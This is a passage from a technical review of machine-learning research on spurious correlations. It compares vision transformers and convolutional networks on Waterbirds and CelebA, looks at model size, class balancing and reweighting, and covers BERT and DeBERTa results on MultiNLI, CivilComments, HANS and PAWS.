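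Worst-group accuracy compares different birds on different backgrounds. Ghosal and colleagues also tested the effect of the background directly, by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto both a water scene and a land scene. Let $x_i$ be one of the two images, $\bar x_i$ the other, $y_i$ the label and $\hat f$ the network's prediction. Their consistency measure is the share of correctly classified images for which the prediction stays the same on the other background:

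$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ \hat f(\bar x_i)=\hat f(x_i)\big]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big]}$$

(The 2022 paper divides by the number of pairs instead. The later journal version corrects the formula and keeps the 93.9% reported for ViT-B/16.)

With the larger pretraining set, consistency was 93.9% for ViT-B/16 and 92.9% for BiT R50x3. With the smaller one, it was 71.9% for DeiT-B/16 and 77.8% for BiT R50x3. The transformer still leads only with the larger set, and its lead has shrunk to one point. So after large-scale pretraining, changing the background alters the two networks' correct predictions about equally often.

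The two measures can disagree because consistency averages over all birds, and more than three-quarters of the birds in Waterbirds are landbirds. High consistency also doesn't require a good classifier, since a network that called every bird a landbird would score perfectly. A network that used only the background would score zero. The test set has 11,788 pairs, the number of photographs in the whole CUB dataset, so it probably includes the 4,795 birds the networks trained on.

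Ghosal and colleagues also tested the networks on scenes with no bird in them. A network that relies on the background may classify an empty forest as a landbird with high confidence. They measured how well each network's confidence separated real Waterbirds images from these scenes, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. ViT-B/16 scored 91.0 and BiT R50x3 scored 59.0. But this score is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, since the smallest transformer, ViT-Ti/16, scored 71.6, higher than any of the BiT networks, even though its worst-group accuracy of 71.7% was lower than theirs.

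### Does global attention help?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that transformers gain robustness from global attention, which lets each patch use information from the whole image. They multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers in ViT-B/16 to estimate how much each patch draws on every other. Patches throughout the image attended most strongly to parts of the bird, such as the beak and claws, including when the image showed a waterbird on land.

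They then restricted attention at test time so that each patch could attend only to patches within a set distance, though the token that summarises the image could still attend to every patch. Worst-group accuracy and consistency fell steadily as the permitted distance shrank. At a distance of 2, the network misclassified every image in the smallest group.

This shows that the fine-tuned ViT depends on long-range attention, but it doesn't show that global attention makes an architecture more robust. The network had learned to use all the patches, so removing most of that information after training would probably damage it whatever made it robust. DeiT-B/16 has the same global attention and reached only 44.6%.

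Networks that train with restricted attention from the start provide a better test. One is Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows that shift between layers. Ghosal and Li (2023) tested it in the journal version of their paper, and local attention evidently doesn't prevent a high score. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, Swin Base scored 87.5% on Waterbirds, five points above DeiT-III Base, a transformer of about the same size with global attention.

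The journal version also shows that global attention doesn't always focus on the bird. ViT-Ti/16 attended mainly to the bird when the background matched it, but mainly to the background when it didn't. Where a network attends may simply reflect how well it has learned to recognise birds.

### Grey hair on CelebA

Ghosal and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference on CelebA. Their task was to recognise grey hair rather than blond hair, so the scores aren't comparable with the usual CelebA results. Of the 4,010 grey-haired people in their training data, 80% were men, a milder imbalance than in the blond-hair task, where 94% of blond people are women.

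| Grey hair, worst group | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 or DeiT-B/16 | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| BiT R50x3 | 89.8% | 88.3% |

ERM with the best transformer scores 94.0% here, while no backbone in the earlier sweep scored above 51% with ERM on blond hair. The transformer beats the convolutional network by 4.2 points when both are pretrained on the larger dataset, but they score nearly the same when pretrained on the smaller one.

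For smaller convolutional networks, the reported effect of pretraining differs between versions of the paper. In the 2022 version, BiT R50x1 scored 90.9% when pretrained on the smaller dataset and 87.7% when pretrained on the larger one, so more pretraining data appeared to hurt. In another version, Ghosal and Li give 83.1% instead of 90.9% for the smaller dataset, so the larger one improves the reported score by 4.6 points.

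### Results with more closely matched pretraining

The original abstract described transformers as more robust than convolutional networks after enough pretraining. The journal abstract drops that comparison and states only that larger transformers and more pretraining data improve robustness. For the journal version, Ghosal and Li also replaced DeiT with DeiT-III, which they tested with both pretraining sets, and added Swin and ConvNeXt. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

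| Network | Family | Parameters | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-1k | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III Base | transformer | 86 million | 82.5% | 69.6% | 12.9 |
| Swin Base | transformer | 87 million | 87.5% | 61.7% | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt Base | convolutional | 88 million | 76.7% | 66.1% | 10.6 |
| DeiT-III Small | transformer | 22 million | 76.2% | 65.1% | 11.1 |
| Swin Tiny | transformer | 28 million | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |
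| ConvNeXt Tiny | convolutional | 28 million | 69.6% | 63.2% | 6.4 |
| BiT R50x1 | convolutional | 24 million | 75.1% | 63.5% | 11.6 |

Pretraining DeiT-III Base on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k adds 12.9 points, compared with 44.7 in the earlier comparison of ViT with DeiT. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from the training recipe or from how well the fine-tuning settings suited DeiT. The reversal also disappears for DeiT-III Base, which beats ConvNeXt Base and BiT R50x3 with either pretraining set. Swin still shows the reversal, since it leads ConvNeXt at both sizes after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and trails it after ImageNet-1k.

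Transformers score highest with the larger pretraining set, but the pretraining recipe alone can account for a lead of that size. ViT-S/16 and DeiT-III Small have essentially the same architecture and were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, yet ViT-S/16 scored 85.5% and DeiT-III Small 76.2%. That 9-point gap is about as large as ViT-B/16's lead over BiT in the original experiment. DeiT-III Small is only one point ahead of BiT R50x1.

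Giving both families the same recipe may not solve the problem, because a recipe can suit one network and not the other. Ghosal and Li varied the augmentation during fine-tuning for two networks of similar size, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions.

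| Augmentation in fine-tuning | DeiT-III Small | BiT R50x1 | Transformer's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.2% | 75.1% | 1.1 |
| RandAugment | 81.2% | 78.7% | 2.5 |
| Mixup | 79.6% | 62.8% | 16.8 |
| CutMix | 77.6% | 40.8% | 36.8 |

If both networks were trained with CutMix, the transformer would look far more robust, mainly because CutMix lowered BiT's result by 34 points. DeiT-III gained only 1.4 points. It had already been trained with heavy augmentation, which may be why Mixup and CutMix did not hurt it. A fairer comparison would tune the training recipe separately for each network, with the same tuning budget.

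### Comparisons between the best networks

Izmailov and colleagues replied to the 2022 paper that their ConvNeXt Large reached 88.9% with ERM, practically the same as ViT-B/16's 89.3%. They saw no qualitative difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks across the whole sweep.

ConvNeXt Large's result shows that a convolutional network can reach a transformer's score on Waterbirds, but not that the two architectures are equally good. ConvNeXt Large is more than twice the size of ViT-B/16 and was pretrained further on ImageNet-1k. The sweep's shared fine-tuning settings were also poor for some of the transformers.

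Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) made a more closely matched comparison in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, a study of how easily an attacker can tell which images a network was trained on. They fine-tuned eight networks on Waterbirds, each with 20 to 30 million parameters. All eight were pretrained on ImageNet-1k and went through the same search over settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over 16 runs.

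| Convolutional network | Worst group | Transformer | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 51.9% | Swin Tiny | 52.1% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 47.7% | DeiT-III Small | 51.5% |
| BiT-S | 42.4% | ViT Small | 43.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | Hiera Tiny | 43.6% |

The best network in each family scored about 52%, and the 0.2-point difference between them is well below the reported uncertainty of about 1.3 points. Scores vary much more within each family, by 17 points among the convolutional networks and 8 among the transformers. The scores are low, probably because each network seems to have trained on only half of the data, including about 28 waterbirds on land.

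Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two families are similarly robust under a fair comparison, and report consistent results for CelebA. They criticise the earlier work for comparing BiT, which had plain pretraining, with transformers trained with an elaborate recipe. That criticism is fair, but it partly applies to their own comparison, which used existing networks pretrained with different recipes. For example, ViT Small and DeiT-III Small share an architecture and a pretraining dataset in that comparison but differ by 8 points.

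Their other criticism is weaker because it compares two different versions of DeiT. Their DeiT-S, a DeiT-III model, scored 4.7 points above the earlier figure of 46.7%, and they take this as a sign of a poor protocol. But the earlier figure is for the original DeiT. In the journal version, DeiT-III Small scored 65.1%.

The two studies' results conflict even for networks with the same name and pretraining dataset. Ghosal and Li found ConvNeXt Tiny 12.5 points ahead of Swin Tiny after ImageNet-1k pretraining, while Zhang and colleagues found it 4 points behind. The studies differed in the amount of training data, the fine-tuning, and perhaps the pretrained weights. A ten-point lead for one family in a single study is therefore weak evidence about architecture.

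### Frozen backbones

Freezing the backbone removes most of the fine-tuning settings from the comparison. When Ghosal and Li trained only a linear classifier on frozen features, ViT-B/16 and BiT R50x3 both scored 68.3% on the worst group. The transformer's 8.8-point lead appeared only with fine-tuning, when it also trained for four times as many steps.

Ghosal and Li take the low frozen scores as evidence that robustness doesn't simply come from strong pretrained features, but they trained the classifier on the skewed data, so a low score doesn't show that the features lacked information about the bird. Some of the classifiers didn't fit the training set. With ViT-S/16, worst-group accuracy was 39.3% in training and 35.9% in testing. This network produces 384 features per image, compared with 2,048 for BiT R50x1, which makes it harder for a linear layer to fit rare training examples.

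Among the frozen networks that Mehta and colleagues tested, switching from ImageNet-1k to SWAG pretraining helped the convolutional RegNetY 16GF more than the similarly sized ViT-B/16. So the larger gain from more pretraining data that Ghosal and colleagues saw in transformers is not a general property of the architecture.

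## Model size, initial weights and class balancing

In Ghosal and Li's journal comparison, the larger DeiT-III, Swin and ConvNeXt networks all scored higher on Waterbirds than smaller ones with the same pretraining. But an earlier, widely cited paper by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that large models could do much worse on the rare groups than small ones. They call a model overparameterized if it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example.

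### Larger models with a reweighted loss

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained 10-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96, where width sets the number of channels in each layer. They don't mention pretrained weights, so these networks almost certainly started from random ones.

In the Waterbirds experiments, the only trained part was a logistic regression. A frozen ImageNet ResNet-18 turned each image into a feature vector $x$, and the regression took $\text{ReLU}(Wx)$ as input, where $W$ is a random matrix with $m$ rows and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Model size was varied by changing $m$ from 1 to 10,000.

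In both cases they minimized a loss that gives every group the same total weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of training images in image $i$'s group. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The paper also runs the same models with plain ERM. The table converts its worst-group errors to accuracies.

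| Dataset | Loss | Best small model | Models that fit all training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | reweighted | 74.4% | below 40% |
| CelebA | ERM | below 50% | below 50% |
| Waterbirds | reweighted | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Waterbirds | ERM | about 56% | about 56% |

The best reweighted models were a ResNet of width 1 on CelebA and a model with 90 random features on Waterbirds, both too small to fit their training data. Larger reweighted models did about as badly on the worst group as ERM, which did poorly there at every size.

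Average accuracy improved with size under both losses. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression problem, a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can improve in-distribution performance.

### Why a perfect fit cancels the weights

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result with a linear model that has one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features.

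1. With enough noise features, the model can fit every training example. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then converges to the classifier with the widest margin, which is the one that needs the smallest weights to classify every example with a margin of at least 1.
2. Reweighting does not change this classifier, because every example must meet the same margin condition whatever its weight in the loss.
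3. A model that relies on one feature has to memorise the examples that this feature gets wrong, by putting weight on the noise particular to each of them. Every memorised example makes the weights larger.
4. A model that uses the spurious feature only has to memorise the $n_{\min}$ examples in the rare groups. A model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all $n$ examples.

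With $\sigma^2$ for the size of the noise and positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, the bounds are

$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}\qquad\qquad\lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

When the rare groups are small enough, the smallest weights that fit the training data rely on the spurious feature. The theorem applies only when at least 99.95% of examples are in the majority groups, which is far more skewed than Waterbirds. But simulations with 90% in the majority groups showed the same pattern, with worst-group accuracy falling from 71.5% to about 45% as the model grew. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with noise, the large models did best.

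The same count gives a rough idea of why a better backbone helps on Waterbirds. A model that uses only the background has to memorise 240 images, while one that uses only the bird has to memorise the images whose bird it can't recognise. Judging by in-distribution accuracy after DFR, that would be about 1,790 images for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 280 for one with ImageNet weights. For the fine-tuned ConvNeXt Large, which gets at least 97.2% right in every group, it would be fewer than 140, so only the ConvNeXt would have less to memorise by using the bird than by using the background. Real networks combine both cues and aren't linear, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, but the three backbones rank in the same order by worst-group accuracy under ERM (6.9%, 74.9% and 88.9%).

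If memorisation is the problem, removing majority images should help, because a model that relies on the core feature would have fewer images to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. After this change, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. On CelebA, a large network reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group, 10.5 points above the best reweighted model, and its average accuracy was no lower.

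Stronger weight decay also helped the large reweighted models by preventing them from fitting the training data perfectly. With stronger weight decay, larger models did better than small ones on Waterbirds, though a small network was still best on CelebA.

### Pretrained networks of different sizes

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied plain ERM when the groups are unknown in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and several depths of VGG, an older convolutional design. They also varied the width of a ResNet-18 and of MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. They then repeated the ResNet experiments starting from random weights.

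The networks were trained until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, and the error was averaged over the last ten epochs, so the results do not depend on early stopping. Besides the blond-hair task, the experiments included a second CelebA task in which the label is lipstick and the misleading cue is earrings.

| Task | Larger networks, ImageNet weights | Larger networks, random weights |
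|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | better on the worst group | little change |
| CelebA, blond hair | little change | little change |
| CelebA, lipstick | little change | little change |

Initial weights changed the effect of size only on Waterbirds, where a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18.39% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18 did. Pham and colleagues don't specify whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points. An error of 40%, for example, would fall to about 33% if the reduction is relative and about 22% if it is in percentage points.

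(Their comparison with group DRO lists ERM's worst-group accuracy as 39.47% on Waterbirds and 58.41% on CelebA. These look like errors entered as accuracies, since the default ERM runs in Sagawa's 2019 paper had errors of 40.0% and 58.9%.)

Larger networks trained from random weights probably fail to improve for different reasons on the two datasets. On Waterbirds, extra layers can't make up for the shortage of images. On CelebA, the problem is mostly in ERM's last layer, and a larger network trained on the same skewed data is no more likely to weight its features well.

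Pham and colleagues also varied the number of random features on Waterbirds, as in the 2020 experiment, but trained with ERM. Worst-group error fell at first, then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features. So in nearly the same setup, increasing model size did not raise worst-group error without reweighting.

They advise using larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, and group DRO when they are available. This seems reasonable for Waterbirds, but the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of pretraining quality. A ResNet-152 is also more accurate on ImageNet than a ResNet-18, so it may simply start with better bird features.

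### Ways to balance the classes

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) argue that these conclusions are too pessimistic because Pham and colleagues did not balance the classes. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one. Balancing classes needs only the ordinary class labels. LaBonte and colleagues compare the three methods that Hill and colleagues also tested: subsetting (discarding images from the larger class), upsampling (drawing the smaller class more often) and upweighting (multiplying the smaller class's loss by the class ratio). They add a fourth, mixture balancing, which discards images from the larger class until it reaches a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, and then upsamples the smaller class to make the classes equal.

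Group counts show how these methods differ. A group's "share" below is the average fraction of examples drawn in training that come from that group or, for upweighting, the group's fraction of the total weight in the loss.

| Rare group | Share, no balancing | Share, any of the four | Images left, subsetting | Images left, 2:1 mixture | Images left, upsampling or upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
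| landbird on water | 3.8% | 2.5% | 56 | 111 | 184 |
| waterbird on land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| blond man | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 |

On Waterbirds, subsetting gave the worst result of the four methods. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to a smaller proportion of landbirds on water. But upsampling reduces that proportion just as much, so a more likely cause is that subsetting discards 128 of the 184 distinct images in that group. CelebA has no small group among its non-blond people, and subsetting worked best there even though it discards 70% of the training set.

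### Collapse during long training

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks until the training loss was close to zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA. With upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on both CelebA and a dataset of online comments, and ended no better than without balancing. With subsetting, it did not collapse on either dataset. Swin and ResNet networks gave similar results to the ConvNeXt-V2 used in the main experiment.

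They believe the network overfits to the rare group in the smaller class. With upsampling, the network sees each portrait of a blond man 5.7 times as often as a portrait of someone who isn't blond. Over 20 passes, it sees each one about 67 times, enough to memorise the pictures without learning what blond men have in common.

The linear theory from 2020 suggests a complementary reason. Upweighting can guide a network only while it still makes errors on the training images, so its effect fades once the network fits them all. Subsetting changes which images the network has to fit, so its effect can last. Neither explanation has been tested directly in these networks.

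The drop in worst-group accuracy comes mostly from the last layer. In Izmailov and colleagues' comparison, a class-balanced ResNet-50 on CelebA lost 31 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, but only about one point when DFR refitted the last layer.

*Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis from the same Georgia Tech research group, reports that upsampling and upweighting whole groups also made a ResNet-50 collapse on CelebA, even though both methods use group labels. DFR also worked better on CelebA when its data was balanced by subsetting than by upsampling or upweighting, regardless of how the data was balanced in the network's first stage of training.

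The collapse explains the weak ERM baseline in LaBonte's 2023 work on last-layer retraining, which noted the fall in worst-group accuracy on CelebA but did not explain it. It is also a problem for JTT and other methods that assume worst-group accuracy rises as ERM continues. LaBonte and colleagues argue that this assumption may hold only with suitable class balancing.

Early stopping can avoid the collapse, but researchers usually use group labels to choose the stopping point. Choosing the balancing method seems easier, because using worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices as using worst-group accuracy: a 2:1 mixture on Waterbirds (81.1%) and subsetting on CelebA (74.1%). Plain upsampling was only 1.2 points behind the mixture on Waterbirds.

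Even the best class balancing leaves CelebA well short of group DRO and DFR, probably because blond men are still rare in the training signal. LaBonte and colleagues also found that, within a class, the features of the smaller group vary more. They measured this with the ratio

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{smaller group}})}{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{larger group}})}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a group's features and $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the direction in which they vary most. Apart from one CelebA run, the ratio was at least 1 for every class. More scattered features are harder for one linear layer to classify, but the scatter could also be a symptom of having learned the group badly.

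### Scaling with balanced classes

To test the effect of model size, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six ConvNeXt-V2 networks with 3.4 to 88 million parameters. Zhang reports that, with mixture balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 69.2% for the smallest network and 81.1% for the largest. The 26-fold increase in size therefore added 11.9 points, or about 2.5 points per doubling. Ghosal and Li gained nearly as much, 10.6 points, by pretraining ConvNeXt Base on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, without changing its size.

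On CelebA, larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks also did better with suitable balancing. On both image datasets, the improvement continued well past the size at which the networks fitted every training image. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, scaling had no effect or lowered worst-group accuracy. The largest declines were on the online comments. Zhang reports that scaling on unbalanced data reduced worst-group accuracy by more than 10% in some cases.

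LaBonte and colleagues then repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with and without class balancing. On Waterbirds, balancing greatly increased the benefit of model size, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, it raised scores at every size but did not make larger ResNets better than small ones. The ResNets span only a fivefold range of sizes, so a weak trend would be harder to see than with ConvNeXt-V2.

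Their conclusion that scaling helps only with appropriate class balancing is a little too strong, since Pham and colleagues found that larger models improved results on Waterbirds without balancing. Balancing seems to matter more on CelebA, where class sizes are less equal and pretraining contributes less to the score.

### What accounts for the disagreement

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy dropped as models grew when they were trained with a group-reweighted loss, while ERM was poor at every size. LaBonte and colleagues describe this result, not quite accurately, as a drop for ResNet-18s trained with ERM on imbalanced classes. Small reweighted models had a large advantage to lose, 16 points on Waterbirds and more than 34 on CelebA, but models trained with ERM had none. Pham and colleagues' finding that size does no harm under ERM therefore does not contradict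 the 2020 result.

How long a reweighted loss keeps its effect depends on whether the model fits its training data perfectly. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) describes earlier results in which weighting the loss is optimal for models too small to fit the data and ineffective for models that can separate it completely. The collapse of upweighting on CelebA looks like a move from the first case towards the second during a single training run.

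Fitting the training data perfectly isn't harmful in itself, as the results for large ConvNeXt-V2 networks show. In the 2020 theory, the harm depends on how noisy the core feature is compared with the spurious one, and pretraining can make the core feature much less noisy. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that this ratio may be favourable on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they leave the question open.

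The experiments also increased model size in different ways. The 2020 Waterbirds experiment added more random combinations of the same frozen ResNet-18 features, so a larger model could memorise more images but had no new information about birds. In the later experiments, each larger model was a separate network with its own features learned from ImageNet. Its gain on Waterbirds may come from those features rather than from its capacity to fit the benchmark.

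The missing experiment is to fine-tune pretrained networks of many sizes with a group-reweighted loss until they fit the data perfectly. Zhang's ResNet-50 results suggest that pretraining would not prevent a collapse on CelebA, but they cover only one model size.

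## Text benchmarks with BERT and DeBERTa

Among the image benchmarks, better pretraining helped most on Waterbirds, where ImageNet already supplies features of birds. Text benchmarks are a different test because the usual text pretraining doesn't include their categories. The standard backbone is BERT, a transformer that Google pretrained on English Wikipedia and books, mainly by having it fill in missing words.

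Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither (neutral). The spurious feature is a negation word, such as "no" or "never", in the second sentence. Izmailov and colleagues give the group sizes.

| Label | Negation word | Training pairs | Share of training set | Validation pairs |
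|---|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | no | 57,498 | 28% | 22,814 |
| contradiction | yes | 11,158 | 5% | 4,634 |
| entailment | no | 67,376 | 33% | 26,949 |
| entailment | yes | 1,521 | 1% | 613 |
| neutral | no | 66,630 | 32% | 26,655 |
| neutral | yes | 1,992 | 1% | 797 |

Of the training pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions. But only 7% of all pairs have one, so the best rule based on negation alone has an in-distribution accuracy of 38%, compared with 33% for guessing. The measure $r$, the fraction of the error signal that remains once a network has learned the spurious feature, is 0.97 for MultiNLI, compared with 0.25 for Waterbirds and 0.91 for CelebA. (With MultiNLI's three classes, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ replaces $2p(1-p)$.) After learning to use negation, a network therefore still has almost as much error signal as before for learning how the sentences relate.

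In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the misleading cue is a mention of a gender, religion, race or sexual orientation. About 16% of the training comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. Scores are hard to interpret without knowing which groups a paper used. Some papers use a coarse version with four groups, and others use 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of a class with one of eight identities. In the coarse version, ERM with BERT scored 61.0% on the worst group and DFR scored 78.8%, according to Izmailov and colleagues. With 16 groups, ERM scored 55.6% and DFR 70.1%, according to Kirichenko and colleagues.

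### Pretraining on MultiNLI

In an appendix, Izmailov and colleagues trained six networks on MultiNLI with ERM for five epochs and then applied DFR. Two were versions of DeBERTa, Microsoft's successor to BERT. DeBERTa represents a word's content and position separately. The last column gives the DFR score of the pretrained features before any training on MultiNLI.

| Backbone | In-distribution, ERM | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, DFR on frozen features |
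|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random weights | 59.1% | 26.0% | 45.4% | – |
| BERT-Base, multilingual pretraining | 80.5% | 62.1% | 72.0% | – |
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 37.4% |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% | 34.4% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 58.5% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 61.8% |

For BERT-Base, English pretraining adds 40 points under ERM and 28 under DFR, while DFR adds 19 points to a randomly initialized model and 8 to the pretrained one. Averaged over the two orders of adding pretraining and DFR, pretraining contributes about 34 of the 48 points gained, or 72%, compared with 62% on Waterbirds and 11% on CelebA.

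The likely reason is that the task is hard, since a network has to learn a good deal of English before it can tell whether one sentence follows from another. A shortage of data can't be the main reason, because MultiNLI has more training examples than CelebA. The spurious feature also doesn't remove much of the error signal.

The training settings probably exaggerate the gap, because the network with random weights had the same learning rate and number of passes as the pretrained ones. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-Base from random weights for up to 20 passes over a larger set of 393,000 MultiNLI pairs. It reached 67.9% average accuracy, which is above the 59.1% here but almost 17 points below their pretrained BERT-Base.

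Among the pretrained networks, model family matters more than size. Under ERM, BERT-Large beats BERT-Base by 4.5 points, while DeBERTa-Base beats BERT-Base by 14.3. The experiment can't separate the effect of DeBERTa's architecture from that of its pretraining.

With plain ERM, DeBERTa-Base also exceeds the 77.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues list for group DRO on BERT. The 2.7-point difference is not a reliable estimate of the backbone's advantage, because the two figures come from different papers and protocols. When Izmailov and colleagues ran group DRO on BERT with early stopping, it reached only 73.5%, which would put DeBERTa-Base 7 points ahead. Even there, the BERT and DeBERTa runs differed in length, and DeBERTa could take longer inputs. Still, changing the backbone seems to help at least as much as the standard robustness method on MultiNLI, as it does on Waterbirds.

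### What fine-tuning adds

On MultiNLI, frozen BERT-Base features give 37.4% after DFR, little better than guessing among three classes, whereas a frozen ResNet-50 scored about 88% on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning BERT raises its MultiNLI score to 73.8%. Training on the benchmark without pretraining gives 45.4%, so BERT needs both pretraining and fine-tuning. DeBERTa's frozen features are much better than BERT's, but fine-tuning still adds 23 to 24 points.

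Despite its low score when frozen, BERT may encode some information about entailment before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may work partly by moving that information to where a linear layer can use it.

MultiNLI is a better test than Waterbirds of whether ERM can learn core features from skewed data. In the main comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, ERM scored 67.5% with its own last layer and group DRO scored 73.5%. After DFR, the scores were 72.6% and 73.3%. All but 0.9 points of group DRO's original 6-point lead therefore came from ERM's last layer, even though the features became usable mainly through fine-tuning. On the coarse version of CivilComments, ERM was 19 points behind group DRO before DFR and 1.5 points ahead afterward. The group DRO figures for text have no error bars and seem to come from single runs.

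Strong weight decay also does more damage on MultiNLI than on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, DFR still scored high after strong weight decay, though frozen ImageNet features would have scored about as well. On MultiNLI, strong weight decay lowered BERT's ERM score to 23.4%, and DFR raised it to only 39.9%, close to the score of frozen BERT.

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted last layers to predict whether the text contains a negation word. Worst-group accuracy was 94.9% for BERT-Base trained from random weights, 83.6% for the pretrained version and 68.3% for DeBERTa-Large. Negation thus tended to be harder to decode from the networks that did better at entailment, although DeBERTa-Base (80.2%) scored slightly higher than BERT-Large (79.0%). They report that fine-tuning makes negation "significantly more" decodable in all four pretrained networks, but the increase was only 2 to 3 points for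 the two DeBERTa models.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

A pretrained network could do well on rare groups because pretraining already enables it to handle their sentences, or because pretraining helps it learn more from the few examples in the training data. Tu and colleagues tested these explanations with another misleading cue in MultiNLI, word overlap. When most words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the label is usually entailment. A separate test set, HANS, contains pairs where this pattern fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists".

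They ran a parallel experiment on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to recognise paraphrases. In QQP, questions made of the same words are usually paraphrases, but in its challenge set, PAWS, swapping words often changes the meaning. The comparison included RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

| Network | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
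|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random weights | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-Base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining improves accuracy on HANS, where random guessing gives 50%, and pretraining on more text or using a larger network improves it further. On PAWS, no network scores much higher than the one with random weights.

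To find out where the gain on HANS came from, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the MultiNLI training data, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell for every network, but removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. After 6.4% of the data was removed, most pretrained networks scored close to chance, though RoBERTa-Large did slightly better. Tu and colleagues concluded that pretrained networks generalise well from a few counterexamples but can't extrapolate to a pattern that is absent from the training data.

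The 6.4% is a large cut, though, at about 25,000 pairs, while only 727 pairs in the training set are exact counterexamples, with every word of the second sentence also in the first. A smaller intervention on QQP is more convincing. Training BERT-Base on QQP together with several other sentence-pair datasets had raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing just 228 counterexamples from QQP's 364,000 pairs erased most of that gain, lowering accuracy to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after removing 228 random pairs.

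The number of counterexamples a network needs depends on how hard they are. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned networks directly on HANS, which uses a handful of sentence templates, all of them soon reached 100% accuracy. With the same number of PAWS examples, about 12,000, they struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long on average, and their grammar is more complex. QQP's few hundred counterexamples are probably too few for a pattern this hard, even after pretraining.

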